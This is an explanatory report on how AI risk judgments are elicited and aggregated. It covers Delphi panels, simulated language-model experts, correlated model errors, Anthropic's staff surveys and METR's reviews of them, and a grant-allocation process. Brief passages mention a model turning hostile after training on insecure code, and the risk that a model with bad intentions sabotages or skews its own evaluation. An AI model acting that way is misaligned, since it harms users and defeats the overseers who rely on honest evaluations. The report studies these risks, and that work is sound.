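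The study's definition of consensus doesn't solve this problem, because it measures agreement at the end. On five-point questions, at least 90% of the answers had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60% (50% in the supplement) had to be exactly on it. The second condition is easier to meet at the ends of the scale, because the median can't be 5 unless at least half the experts answered 5, but it can be 3 when fewer than half answered 3. This may partly explain why the experts reached consensus on 81% of the cases they rated "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those they rated "moderately vulnerable."

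The team's recruitment probably made the experts' errors more alike. The team compiled a list of conference attendees, authors and people colleagues had recommended, and asked participants to nominate others. Of the 826 people it invited in these two ways, 163 completed the survey. Other participants came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. People who recommend each other have often read the same papers, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be unusually worried about AI. Experts also rated only the risks in their own fields, and they may be even more worried about those.

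The headline number of 272 overstates how many people each estimate relies on. Between 34 and 163 experts claimed expertise in any one risk, and correlated errors would make the number of independent opinions much smaller still.

### Nine risk models and too few experts

SaferAI then built a method for estimating the total damage from an AI risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break a type of cyberattack into four parts: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does. Multiplying these gives the expected damage per year. Experts first consider a world without useful AI, then estimate how each part would change as AI models become able to solve harder tasks.

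*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited agreed to take part. They worked on the model for only one kind of attack, ransomware against smaller businesses. Even that model required 50 estimates from each expert in each round, with a range and a reason for every one. The experts made both rounds of estimates in their own time, with an online discussion in between.

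For the whole set of models, the team used simulated experts. It wrote five descriptions of cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds and had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, answer as each of them. The simulated experts gave only one round of estimates because early tests suggested that a second round changed little. A human expert then checked the results for implausible numbers.

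On the ransomware model, which both kinds of panel estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the method multiplies these estimates together, errors in the same direction can compound into a very large one. If one panel's estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are each half of another panel's, its estimate of total damage will be an eighth as large. The human experts' estimate of how much AI would increase the total damage was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'.

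Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth, but both made visible mistakes. The simulated experts sometimes predicted that a more capable AI model would help attackers less than a weaker one, even though their instructions specified that it could do everything the weaker one could. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that value.

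The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues recognize that this could be genuine agreement or a lack of diversity.

### Building a Delphi panel out of language models

Lorenz and Fritz automated the entire Delphi procedure. Each simulated panelist gets the question, the relevant evidence, and instructions that explain the process and describe a persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. It then produces an estimate with a written reason. A language model also acts as the mediator, writing the anonymous summary that the panelists see before they revise.

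Lorenz and Fritz tested how accurately such panels can estimate, using three cybersecurity benchmarks on which many AI systems already had published scores. They hid one score, showed the panel the others and asked it to estimate the missing one. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the correlations between estimated and actual scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.98, and the estimates were off by about 5 percentage points on average.

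These correlations are impressive, but the task was easier than estimating a risk. A panelist who recognizes the names of the AI systems can place the missing score between those of a weaker and a stronger system. When the researchers removed the system and benchmark names, the correlation was negative on two of the three benchmarks. The third benchmark covers three kinds of task of very different difficulty, and predicting the average for each kind gives a correlation of 0.79. The models' errors were roughly three to four times as large when they had to estimate the Cybench scores without seeing any others, so they weren't just reciting scores from memory.

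This test also had only one round, with no feedback, so it didn't test the Delphi part of the procedure. It is evidence that averaging a few answers from a language model can work well on a question with good comparison data. The panelists' ranges were less reliable than their averages, containing the true score 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark and model.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated SaferAI's two studies with simulated panels and two rounds. In the malware workshop, the final estimates of human groups A and B had differed by 16.6 points on average, counting the people who left early. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from group A by 5.0 points, and the Opus panel by 12.8. GPT-5.1 was therefore closer to group A than group B was, but that is an easy standard to meet. Group A had three or four people, and any panel that agrees with it must disagree with group B.

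In the ransomware study, the simulated panels again came close to the human experts on probabilities but not always on quantities. For one question, the panels estimated how many groups of attackers there would be if AI could solve the hardest task, given a baseline of 10 without AI. The human median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27, and Opus's was 175. Both simulated panels mentioned the same obstacles, such as law enforcement, and their written reasons didn't explain the difference.

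The most revealing case was a question about the average ransom payment. According to the experts' worksheet, 30% of victims pay, and their average payment is $550,000. The question didn't make clear whether to estimate the average among victims who pay or among all victims, which would be $165,000 (30% of $550,000). The human experts started from $550,000, as intended. In each of the two simulated panels, four of the five panelists started from $165,000, and the one playing a defensive security specialist started from $550,000.

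The mediator in the Opus panel reported an average of $254,000 and mentioned that one expert was notably higher. The specialist then cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, explaining that it was an outlier. The feedback had moved the only panelist that interpreted the question correctly toward the wrong interpretation. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the specialist kept its estimate and suggested that the others had confused the size of a ransom with the chance that it would be paid. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every panelist's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000.

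A human Delphi could go wrong in the same way, since its outliers also learn that they are outliers. Lorenz and Fritz fixed the problem by finding out why the answers differed before asking anyone to revise. They could do this because they had a record of each panelist's reasoning and could rerun the whole panel within minutes. Human experts would have remembered their first answers, and reconvening them would have taken far longer.

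### Why five personas are not five experts

In a simulated panel, each persona's first answer can come from a separate query that includes none of the other answers. But the personas all run on the same model, with the same training and the same gaps in knowledge, so their answers are independent only in procedure.

Suppose all of a model's personas share an error of typically 10 points, and each persona adds an independent error of typically 2 points. One persona's typical error is then the square root of 10² + 2², or 10.2 points. Averaging five personas reduces only the independent part, leaving a typical error of the square root of 10² + 2²/5, or 10.04 points. The average is hardly more accurate than one persona's estimate, but the five answers are so close together that it looks very certain.

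Lorenz and Fritz measured how much the personas mattered in the ransomware study. The table gives the average difference between two panelists' estimates.

| What differed between the panelists | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Persona, on the same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Model, with the same persona | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Changing the model made twice as much difference as changing the persona, and about nine times as much after feedback. Replacing the specialists in the malware study with five identical "superforecasters" changed the panel's average by only 2 to 3 points. The personas seem to affect how the answers sound more than they affect the numbers.

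Human experts converged too, but less than the Opus personas. By Lorenz and Fritz's measure, the spread among SaferAI's nine experts fell about 25% between rounds, from 0.73 to 0.55, while the Opus panel's fell about 60%, from 0.49 to 0.19. The GPT-5.1 panel started at only 0.10, so it had little room to converge. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and from differences between models, rather than from how closely the final answers agree.

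Using models from several companies should help, though perhaps not by much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how hundreds of models answered thousands of multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models often agree by both being right. In one large collection of results, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% that random guessing would produce. In another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

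Models' mistakes were more alike when the models came from the same company. More accurate models also made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different companies. A panel organizer who picks the best model from each company may therefore get less diversity than expected.

Part of this agreement could come from the questions. If one wrong answer is especially tempting, people answering independently will choose it too. If the answer key contains a mistake, good models will agree on an answer that is marked wrong. Kim and colleagues didn't compare the models with people on the same questions, so their figures don't show that a panel of models is less diverse than a human one.

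Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, examined forecasts, which are closer to what a risk panel produces. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 Metaculus questions whose answers were already known. Pairwise correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. By the formula for the variance of an average, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, and at 0.2, three people would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones.

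The comparison between models and people is uncertain because the human figures come from other studies, which used different questions. Errors on yes-or-no questions can also be highly correlated without any shared bias. If two forecasters say 50% on every question, both are always off by 50 points in the same direction, so their errors have a correlation of 1. A fairer test would calculate the correlation for human forecasters on the same 568 questions. The three models are also old, and better models may make even more similar mistakes if the pattern Kim and colleagues found has continued.

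When models share mistakes, a majority vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The vote may also have done worse because weaker models had as many votes as the best one. An organizer can't know which model is best until someone grades the answers, and a risk panel's answers may never be graded.

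The simulated cybersecurity panels, run on models from two rival companies, shared some errors but not others. Panels from both companies' models misread the ransom question in the same way, with the same four-to-one split, but their estimates of the number of attackers differed by a factor of more than six. An organizer can therefore learn something by running a second model, particularly when the two disagree. When they agree, it is safer to count them as slightly more than one opinion.

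### When human experts consult the same assistant

Human panels can also lose independence if their members use AI. Suppose ten experts each ask the same assistant about a risk before writing down their first estimates. The estimates count as blind because nobody has seen a colleague's answer, but the assistant has influenced all ten.

The formula for averages shows how much accuracy the panel could lose this way. The ten experts in the earlier example, who had all read the same reports, each have an error variance of 1, and their average has an error variance of 0.37. The assistant's errors are unrelated to theirs but have a variance of 2, so it is less accurate than any of them. Each expert moves halfway toward the assistant's answer.

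Every expert becomes more accurate on average. Half of each expert's own error remains, along with half of the assistant's, so the variance is 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 = 0.75. But the panel's average gets worse, because the assistant's error is now in all ten answers and doesn't cancel out:

1/4 × 0.37 + 1/4 × 2 = 0.59.

The organizer would do better to have the experts answer without the assistant and count the assistant as an eleventh panelist. The assistant would then lower the variance to 0.32, like the less accurate outsider in the earlier example.

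Consulting the assistant first does less harm when the assistant is better. If it is as accurate as one expert, the panel's variance falls slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. Adding it as an eleventh panelist instead gives a lower variance, 0.31. An assistant much more accurate than the experts would change the advice, because the panel would then benefit from giving it far more than one vote in eleven.

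These numbers are based on the assumption that the assistant's errors are unrelated to the experts', which is probably too optimistic. Language models learn from what people write, including what experts write about AI risk. Spiro found that even before ChatGPT came out, Metaculus forecasters tended to be too high or too low on the same subjects as the models. That comparison covered only five subjects, so it is weak evidence that assistants repeat mistakes people already make.

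Spiro also tested whether assistants had started to influence forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The site's forecasts moved somewhat toward the forecasts the models would have given. But the models were often closer to the truth, and forecasters would have moved toward the truth anyway as news came in. After allowing for this, Spiro found no clear influence from the models.

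This is weak reassurance. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, and its results are compatible with either no influence or a meaningful one. It measured the change as of early 2023, when few forecasters can have been using ChatGPT regularly, and it used later models' predictions as a stand-in for what people would have read at the time. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models' predictions. An expert answering 50 questions about ransomware in the evenings might be more tempted to defer.

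Organizers can themselves give all participants the same material that an AI wrote or helped write. SaferAI used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help write the hacking puzzle descriptions that every workshop participant read, though one of Cybench's creators checked them. In the Delphi with 272 experts, an AI-generated summary appeared above the comments on a risk. The experts could open the full list of comments, but busy ones may have read only the summary. If the summary gave too much weight to one argument, everyone rating that risk saw the same distortion.

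Organizers can ask panelists for a first estimate before anyone uses an AI assistant, then let them consult whatever they like and answer again. This makes more sense than banning assistants, which would be hard to enforce and would deprive experts of a useful way to find evidence. Organizers can also ask which assistant each panelist used and what number it gave, if any. With enough panelists, they could randomly assign half to use an assistant before their first estimate and compare the spread of the two halves' answers. On questions that resolve within a year or so, they could also compare the accuracy of the two halves' averages.

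## Surveys, predictions and red teams inside AI safety organizations

AI companies rely heavily on their own employees to judge whether a new model is dangerous. Employees know the models well and can answer within days, but they work for the company whose product they are judging. A survey that Anthropic ran in early 2026 is one of the best-documented examples, because an outside organization examined it and published the faults it found.

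### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy required extra precautions for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic would have to explain in writing what could go wrong if the model pursued goals of its own, and how it had reduced those risks to an acceptable level. The company had built automated tests to show that its models were below this threshold, but Claude Opus 4.6 was by then passing most of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model therefore bases its judgment about the threshold mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

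Survey participants judged whether there was a better than 50% chance that, within three months, the company could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. They were to assume improvements in the model's tools and "scaffolding," the software that helps a model work through long tasks. Eleven thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already replace such a researcher.

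Anthropic then contacted the five who hadn't answered "unlikely." Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The company reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model could become such a replacement within three months.

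The full system card includes both the first answers and the final count. But in its Risk Report from the same month, Anthropic summarized the survey by stating that no participant believed the model met the threshold "as defined." Anyone who saw only that summary would reasonably have assumed that all 16 had agreed from the start.

Asking people what they meant can catch misreadings like those in the reef study. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, which can bias a count even if nobody feels pressured.

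Suppose four of the 16 really think a replacement is likely, but three people tick the wrong box. One of the four ticks "unlikely," and two of the other twelve tick "likely." The first count is then five to eleven, as it was here. If the company talks only to the five, it corrects two of the mistakes but counts three believers instead of four, because it never speaks to the one who ticked "unlikely." Talking to all 16 would have avoided this, as would talking to the five and a random handful of the others.

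### What METR found

METR, which tests AI systems, reviewed this part of the Risk Report in March and April 2026. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists the follow-up conversations among its minor objections. METR thought employees might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey, but it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these five hard. However, METR had seen only summaries of the conversations.

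METR was more concerned about the answer options. The most reassuring one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)," which all 16 participants would have chosen whether they put the chance at 1% or 40%. Anthropic was arguing that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, and a 40% chance that the model would soon match a junior researcher would be poor support for that. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

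The wording also hinted at the answer the company expected. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey," and ASL-4 was the safety level the company was trying to rule out. An opening statement told participants that their answers would be one of the main inputs to that decision. The crucial question was in a table whose heading asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months." METR thought this could lead employees to understate what the model could do. It rated the problem as minor and didn't think telling people the survey's purpose was inappropriate in itself.

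METR also counted the small number of responses as a minor weakness. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 respondents at random and all of them had answered "unlikely" straight away, as many as 17% of its technical staff could have disagreed, since a random sample of that size would still include none of those people 5% of the time.

In correspondence, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted this person as a "no" because they were "clearly answering something different." In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) called this miscount a significant issue. METR suggested reporting that one participant had not answered directly and that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up. Fifteen out of 16 is still a large majority, but a single missing answer undermines the company's claim that nobody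 disagreed.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied mainly on outside evidence, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It also pointed out that a better survey wouldn't have settled the question, because AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction.

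The survey can't have been anonymous to its organizers, because they knew whom to contact. Knowing the names let Anthropic clear up misunderstandings, but it also meant a participant who gave a worrying answer could expect a message about it. Anthropic doesn't mention whether participants could see one another's answers, so it isn't clear whether the estimates were blind. In future surveys, someone outside the company could hold the names, question people on both sides and give managers only the totals.

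### How the survey changed from model to model

Anthropic had run similar surveys before. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes one of seven researchers in 2025. The next, for Claude Opus 4.5, had 18 participants, most of them among the company's 30 heaviest users of its programming assistant. In 2026, after the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview.

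| Model | Participants | Answers suggesting that it could replace an entry-level researcher | Did Anthropic follow up on them? | Rule for interpreting the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | None | – | Set in advance |
| Opus 4.5 | 18 | 2 said "near-complete," with caveats | None mentioned | Set in advance |
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2 said already; 3 said likely within three months | Yes | None set in advance |
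| Mythos Preview | 18 | 1 said already; 4 gave a 50% chance within three months | No | None mentioned |

In the first two surveys, Anthropic would consider the threshold ruled out if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher's job and the median estimate of its productivity boost was below threefold. A rule like this stops a company from deciding what counts as a worrying result after it has seen the answers. But this one was very lenient, because Anthropic could still have ruled out the threshold if eight of the 18 people in the Opus 4.5 survey had said the model could do a junior researcher's whole job.

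Anthropic had no fixed rule for Opus 4.6, though it expected a model over the threshold to get many positive answers. The first answers would easily have satisfied the old rule, because five out of 16 is fewer than half and the median participant thought the model made them twice as productive. The newer question differed from the old one by also asking about improvements over the next three months. Still, Anthropic could have published the five answers unchanged and reached the same decision.

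Anthropic also changed whom it surveyed for Opus 4.6, deliberately including people in general research and maintenance roles because heavy users might have work that is unusually easy to automate. This makes the sample more representative, but someone who has barely used a model may not know what it can do. Participants in the two earlier surveys had each spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work. Anthropic doesn't mention such a requirement for Opus 4.6, and METR asked it to describe in future what access participants had and for how long.

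Anthropic left the Mythos Preview answers unchanged, which makes for a better public record. However, it suspected that a "clarifying dialogue" would again have reduced the number of positive answers. A company that assumes this every time will give employees' warnings very little weight, whether or not anyone talks to the employees. It would be fairer to assume that some of the "unlikely" answers would change as well.

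By then the survey mattered less to Anthropic's decision. The new threshold was whether a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on everyday use of the model and on the qualitative judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, who had talked to employees and observed their work. That may well be a good way to learn about a model, but informal conversations are even harder for outsiders to check than a flawed survey, and the opinions the officer heard may not have been independent.

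The productivity estimates are also ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for reporting a fourfold boost from Mythos Preview without explaining what this meant. It could mean that having the AI is as useful to the company as having all its employees work four times as fast at everything, including meetings, or that people would need four times as long to do their current tasks without AI. The boost can be much larger by the second measure, because people use AI for low-value work they would otherwise have skipped. Redwood's best guess by the first measure was only about 1.55-fold.

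If survey participants interpret a question differently, averaging their answers won't cancel out the confusion, even if everyone answers privately. Redwood recommended publishing the exact question and how long people spent on it, and ideally having a third party conduct such surveys at several companies. It was also more interested in the views of employees who understand the definitions and have thought carefully about the subject than in a representative sample. This is the opposite of the change Anthropic made for Opus 4.6. Redwood's approach seems better for judging how useful AI is to the company as a whole, but a few well-informed enthusiasts could easily share the same mistakes.

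### Predictions recorded before results

METR had particular reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them. In its 2025 randomized trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. It collected forecasts of the result beforehand and asked the programmers to estimate it after they had finished.

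| Source | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterward | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The forecasts make it hard to claim in hindsight that the slowdown was obvious. All three groups were wrong in the same direction, so combining their answers wouldn't have helped. The plain average of the three forecasts is a time saving of about 34%, further from the truth than the programmers' own forecast.

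After doing the work, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them time, which is a more serious problem for staff surveys. After weeks of using a tool, they apparently still couldn't tell whether it made them faster. METR cited this experience when it doubted that Anthropic's employees could give well-calibrated answers. However, the trial was small and tested early-2025 tools on one kind of work. It is a good reason to distrust the size of the boosts that Anthropic's staff reported for later models, which ranged from 30% to 700% for Opus 4.6, but not to conclude that those models slowed the staff down.

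*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues, reports that a language model trained to write insecure code without warning the user started giving hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Before releasing the paper, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in among invented ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising.

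Because the survey mixed real and invented results, respondents couldn't tell from the question which ones had happened. If the team had described only the real result and asked whether it was surprising, people might have guessed that it had happened, and some would then have found it obvious. However, the team already knew its results when it ran the survey, so the survey protects against readers' hindsight but not against a team that tries many experiments and presents the most striking one as what it set out to test. To guard against that, a team has to write down its plans and expectations before it sees the data.

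The two surveys also differ in how precisely their answers can be scored. The error in a forecast of a 24% saving can be measured, but "very surprising" could mean a 1% chance to one person and a 15% chance to another. Neither survey produced a long record of forecasts by the same people.

A safety threshold set in advance is much like a recorded prediction, since it commits a company to an interpretation of the result. In one of Anthropic's tests, experts use a model to help plan the steps for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and graders count the critical mistakes in the plan, up to a maximum of 18. In earlier rounds, the company treated an average below 4.5 mistakes as an important warning sign. It lowered this threshold to 1.8 for Opus 4.6, so a model would have to be considerably more helpful to reach it. Anthropic said further analysis and conversations with experts had convinced it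 that the new number was more realistic.

The change did not affect the outcome this time, because plans made with Opus 4.6 had 6.6 critical mistakes on average, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.5. But companies have an incentive to relax a threshold as their models get close to it. Anthropic published the old and new numbers side by side, so readers can at least see whether a model would have crossed the original threshold.

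### A poll of DeepMind's alignment team

Research teams can also poll their members about broad arguments that no single experiment will settle. In June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, published a list of 43 points explaining why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. Members of DeepMind's alignment team discussed the list and rated how much they agreed with each argument. Victoria Krakovna published the ratings that August in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*.

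Eight people took part. Krakovna reported their ratings and comments anonymously and sorted each row of ratings from agreement to disagreement, so that readers couldn't track one person's ratings down a column. This made it easier to disagree in public with a colleague or a well-known writer. But it also hid whether one or two people accounted for most of the disagreement or whether everyone objected to something different.

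It would be wrong to treat the eight people's ratings as independent judgments, even though their names were hidden from readers. Krakovna mentions team discussions of the arguments in the introduction but doesn't say whether members could see each other's ratings while entering their own. Even if they couldn't, they may have discussed the arguments before rating them.

The ratings showed disagreement, which makes it less likely that the team was under strong pressure to conform. For example, the team mostly rejected Yudkowsky's claim that someone would need to carry out a "pivotal act," a single drastic action that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI.

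Krakovna also reported that people often agreed with an argument as stated but thought it mattered less for the overall danger than Yudkowsky did. Some of them then chose a middling answer, so the same rating could stand for two different opinions, a problem that privacy wouldn't have solved. Krakovna suggested asking separately whether each statement was true and whether it had the implications Yudkowsky claimed. In the Anthropic survey, some participants similarly seem to have answered a different question from the one the company meant to ask. An organizer can catch this kind of problem by trying out the form on two or three people and asking them to explain their answers.

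### Critics inside and outside the company

In 2024, Anthropic announced an Alignment Stress-Testing team to look for flaws in the company's safety claims and ways its safety methods could fail. When Anthropic assesses a new model, other teams test it and write a report on its capabilities, and the stress-testing team writes a critique of that report. Both documents go to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who decide which safeguards the model needs.

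This team has advantages over the devil's advocates in the experiments on assigned dissent. Its members criticize safety claims as their regular work, so they have time and expertise, and they don't have to defend opinions they don't hold. They also get involved before the decision. But they work for the people they advise, and they start with a report that already contains a conclusion. To get a blind estimate, the company could give the team the raw test results and ask for a verdict before showing it the report.

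An outside reviewer can be freer to disagree, depending on the terms. METR reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report under a mutual nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic review the text before publication. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, although METR could then point out that something was missing. Anthropic also had a general veto over publication. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14 and two finished versions on April 27.

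| | Stress-testing team | METR's review |
|---|---|---|
| Works for | Anthropic | METR |
| When it criticized the claims | Before the company chose its safeguards | After the model's release |
| Saw the company's conclusion first | Yes | Yes |
| Had its own tests of the model | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Could Anthropic prevent publication? | Yes, as the employer | Yes, by veto |

The company didn't use its veto or redact anything. METR could also tell people throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if the review never appeared. Reviewers can soften their criticism to avoid a veto, but there is little sign of that here, since METR publicly called the company's evidence inadequate. Even so, the harshest reviews might be missing from the published reviews as a group.

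The nondisclosure agreement also had benefits. METR learned about the missing survey response only because Anthropic shared unpublished information. An outsider without such an agreement could not have discovered the miscount, despite being free to criticize the company.

Sharing drafts creates another risk: a company can fix its report before the criticism comes out, so readers never learn that anything was wrong. METR dealt with this by publishing two reviews. The original covers the Risk Report as it stood on April 27. The updated one omits two objections, including the one about the missing response, because METR expected Anthropic to fix those problems. METR recommends reading the original. This is a good solution because the company can correct its mistakes and the public can still see what they were.

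METR based its conclusion partly on different evidence from Anthropic's, so its agreement is more valuable than a second opinion on the same documents. This is especially important because Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it and to analyze the results. Anthropic didn't think this posed a significant risk, but acknowledged that a model with bad intentions could influence its own evaluation this way. A critic who relies on the same results could repeat any resulting error, and METR's separate tests offer some protection against that.

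METR's review came out in May 2026, about three months after Anthropic released the model, so it could affect later reports but not that release. The stress-testing team did its work in time, but the company controlled it. Using both kinds of critic makes sense because each makes up for the other's weakness. Anthropic did this publicly in 2025, when it released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, about the danger of its models deliberately undermining people's work, together with an internal review and one by METR.

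For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received drafts with and without the passages that Anthropic planned to black out. It again received an unredacted copy for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, the stress-testing team and technical employees more broadly could also read the redacted passages of the Opus 4.6 report. A critic who has seen such passages can judge whether they support the argument, whereas an ordinary reader has to trust the company.

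Outside review also depends on someone asking for it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of Anthropic's August 2026 report but had not. Mowshowitz thought the trust should at least request one next time.

METR has tried to limit companies' control over its reviews to the removal of sensitive information. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed risks from AI companies' internal use of their models, and the companies had no right to approve the industry-wide publication. METR considered this a meaningful improvement but cautioned that the project was a pilot and not designed to provide robust accountability.

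## How AI safety grantmakers collect and combine judgments

A funder of AI safety research may never learn whether a grant made the world safer, so it has to rely on the opinions of people who know the field, many of whom know each other. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly directs the money of the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, uses a method called the S-process (short for "simulation process"). Each adviser directs part of the money, and the fund doesn't average their opinions or have them vote on grants. The sums have grown quickly. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists about $2 million for a round in late 2019, and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended $34.3 million.

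### How the S-process divides the money

A round works roughly like this:

1. The fund and Tallinn invite a group of "recommenders" to evaluate the applications.
2. For every applicant, each recommender draws a curve showing how valuable each further dollar would be. In 2021, recommenders did this by choosing the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends in between. An imaginary applicant called "hold" stood for saving the money for a later round.
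3. The recommenders discuss the applicants and adjust their curves until the end of the last meeting. They choose what to discuss by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as they like.
4. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he wants to rely on each of them.
5. Software goes around the recommenders in turn. At each turn, it gives a little money ($1,000 in 2021) to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most, taking account of what the applicant has already received.
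6. Tallinn can make final adjustments.

The software can rerun the allocation whenever someone changes a curve, so Tallinn can see where another million dollars would go before committing it.

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each direct $100,000 in two turns of $50,000. The applicants are a group that tests AI models, a policy institute and an unusual theory project. The table shows how much each recommender values a dollar of the first and second $50,000 given to each applicant.

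| Applicant | Ana: first, second | Ben: first, second | Average: first, second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing group | 6, 5 | 9, 7 | 7.5, 6 |
| Policy institute | 5, 4 | 8, 6 | 6.5, 5 |
| Theory project | 9, 7 | 0, 0 | 4.5, 3.5 |

Ana goes first and funds the theory project, which she values at 9. Ben funds the testing group. Ana then gives the theory project another $50,000, her best remaining option, which she values at 7, and Ben funds the policy institute. The theory project ends up with $100,000 and the other two with $50,000 each.

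If Ana and Ben had averaged their curves first, the four best uses of the money would have been the first and second $50,000 for each of the testing group and the policy institute, and the theory project would have received nothing.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process deliberately favors projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone likes, according to its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. This could be a good idea when a strange project is excellent but hard to recognize as such. If each of six recommenders independently has a 30% chance of seeing that it is excellent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%, while the chance that a majority does is only 7%.

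Bad projects also benefit. If each recommender has a 10% chance of strongly favoring a bad project by mistake, the project finds at least one backer 47% of the time but wins a majority only about 0.1% of the time. Often this only wastes money, but some projects could do real harm. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse. When any one member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides, and that person may be the most mistaken.

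Ben's zero for the theory project could mean that he thinks it is useless or dangerous. The algorithm treats both opinions the same way. After taking part in a 2021 round, Zvi Mowshowitz suggested letting recommenders enter negative numbers that everyone could see.

The 88% figure also depends on the recommenders judging separately. If all six always reacted the same way, the excellent project's chance of finding a backer would fall to 30%. The S-process therefore gets much of its value from differences of opinion, which discussion can easily reduce.

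### Why a recommender might hide enthusiasm

The S-process also gives recommenders a reason to misreport their values. Suppose Ana really values the testing group's first $50,000 at 10, and everything else in the table stays the same. If she reports that value, she funds the testing group on her first turn. Ben then funds the policy institute, Ana funds the theory project, and Ben gives the testing group its second $50,000. By Ana's values, the four grants are worth 10 + 5 + 5 + 9 = 29.

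If Ana instead pretends to value the testing group at 6, Ben pays for its first $50,000 and she can spend both turns on the theory project. The grants are then worth 10 + 5 + 9 + 7 = 31 to her. She gains by hiding her enthusiasm for something she expects Ben to fund. The gain comes partly from the large steps in this example and from Ana going first, but grantmakers face the same temptation in real rounds.

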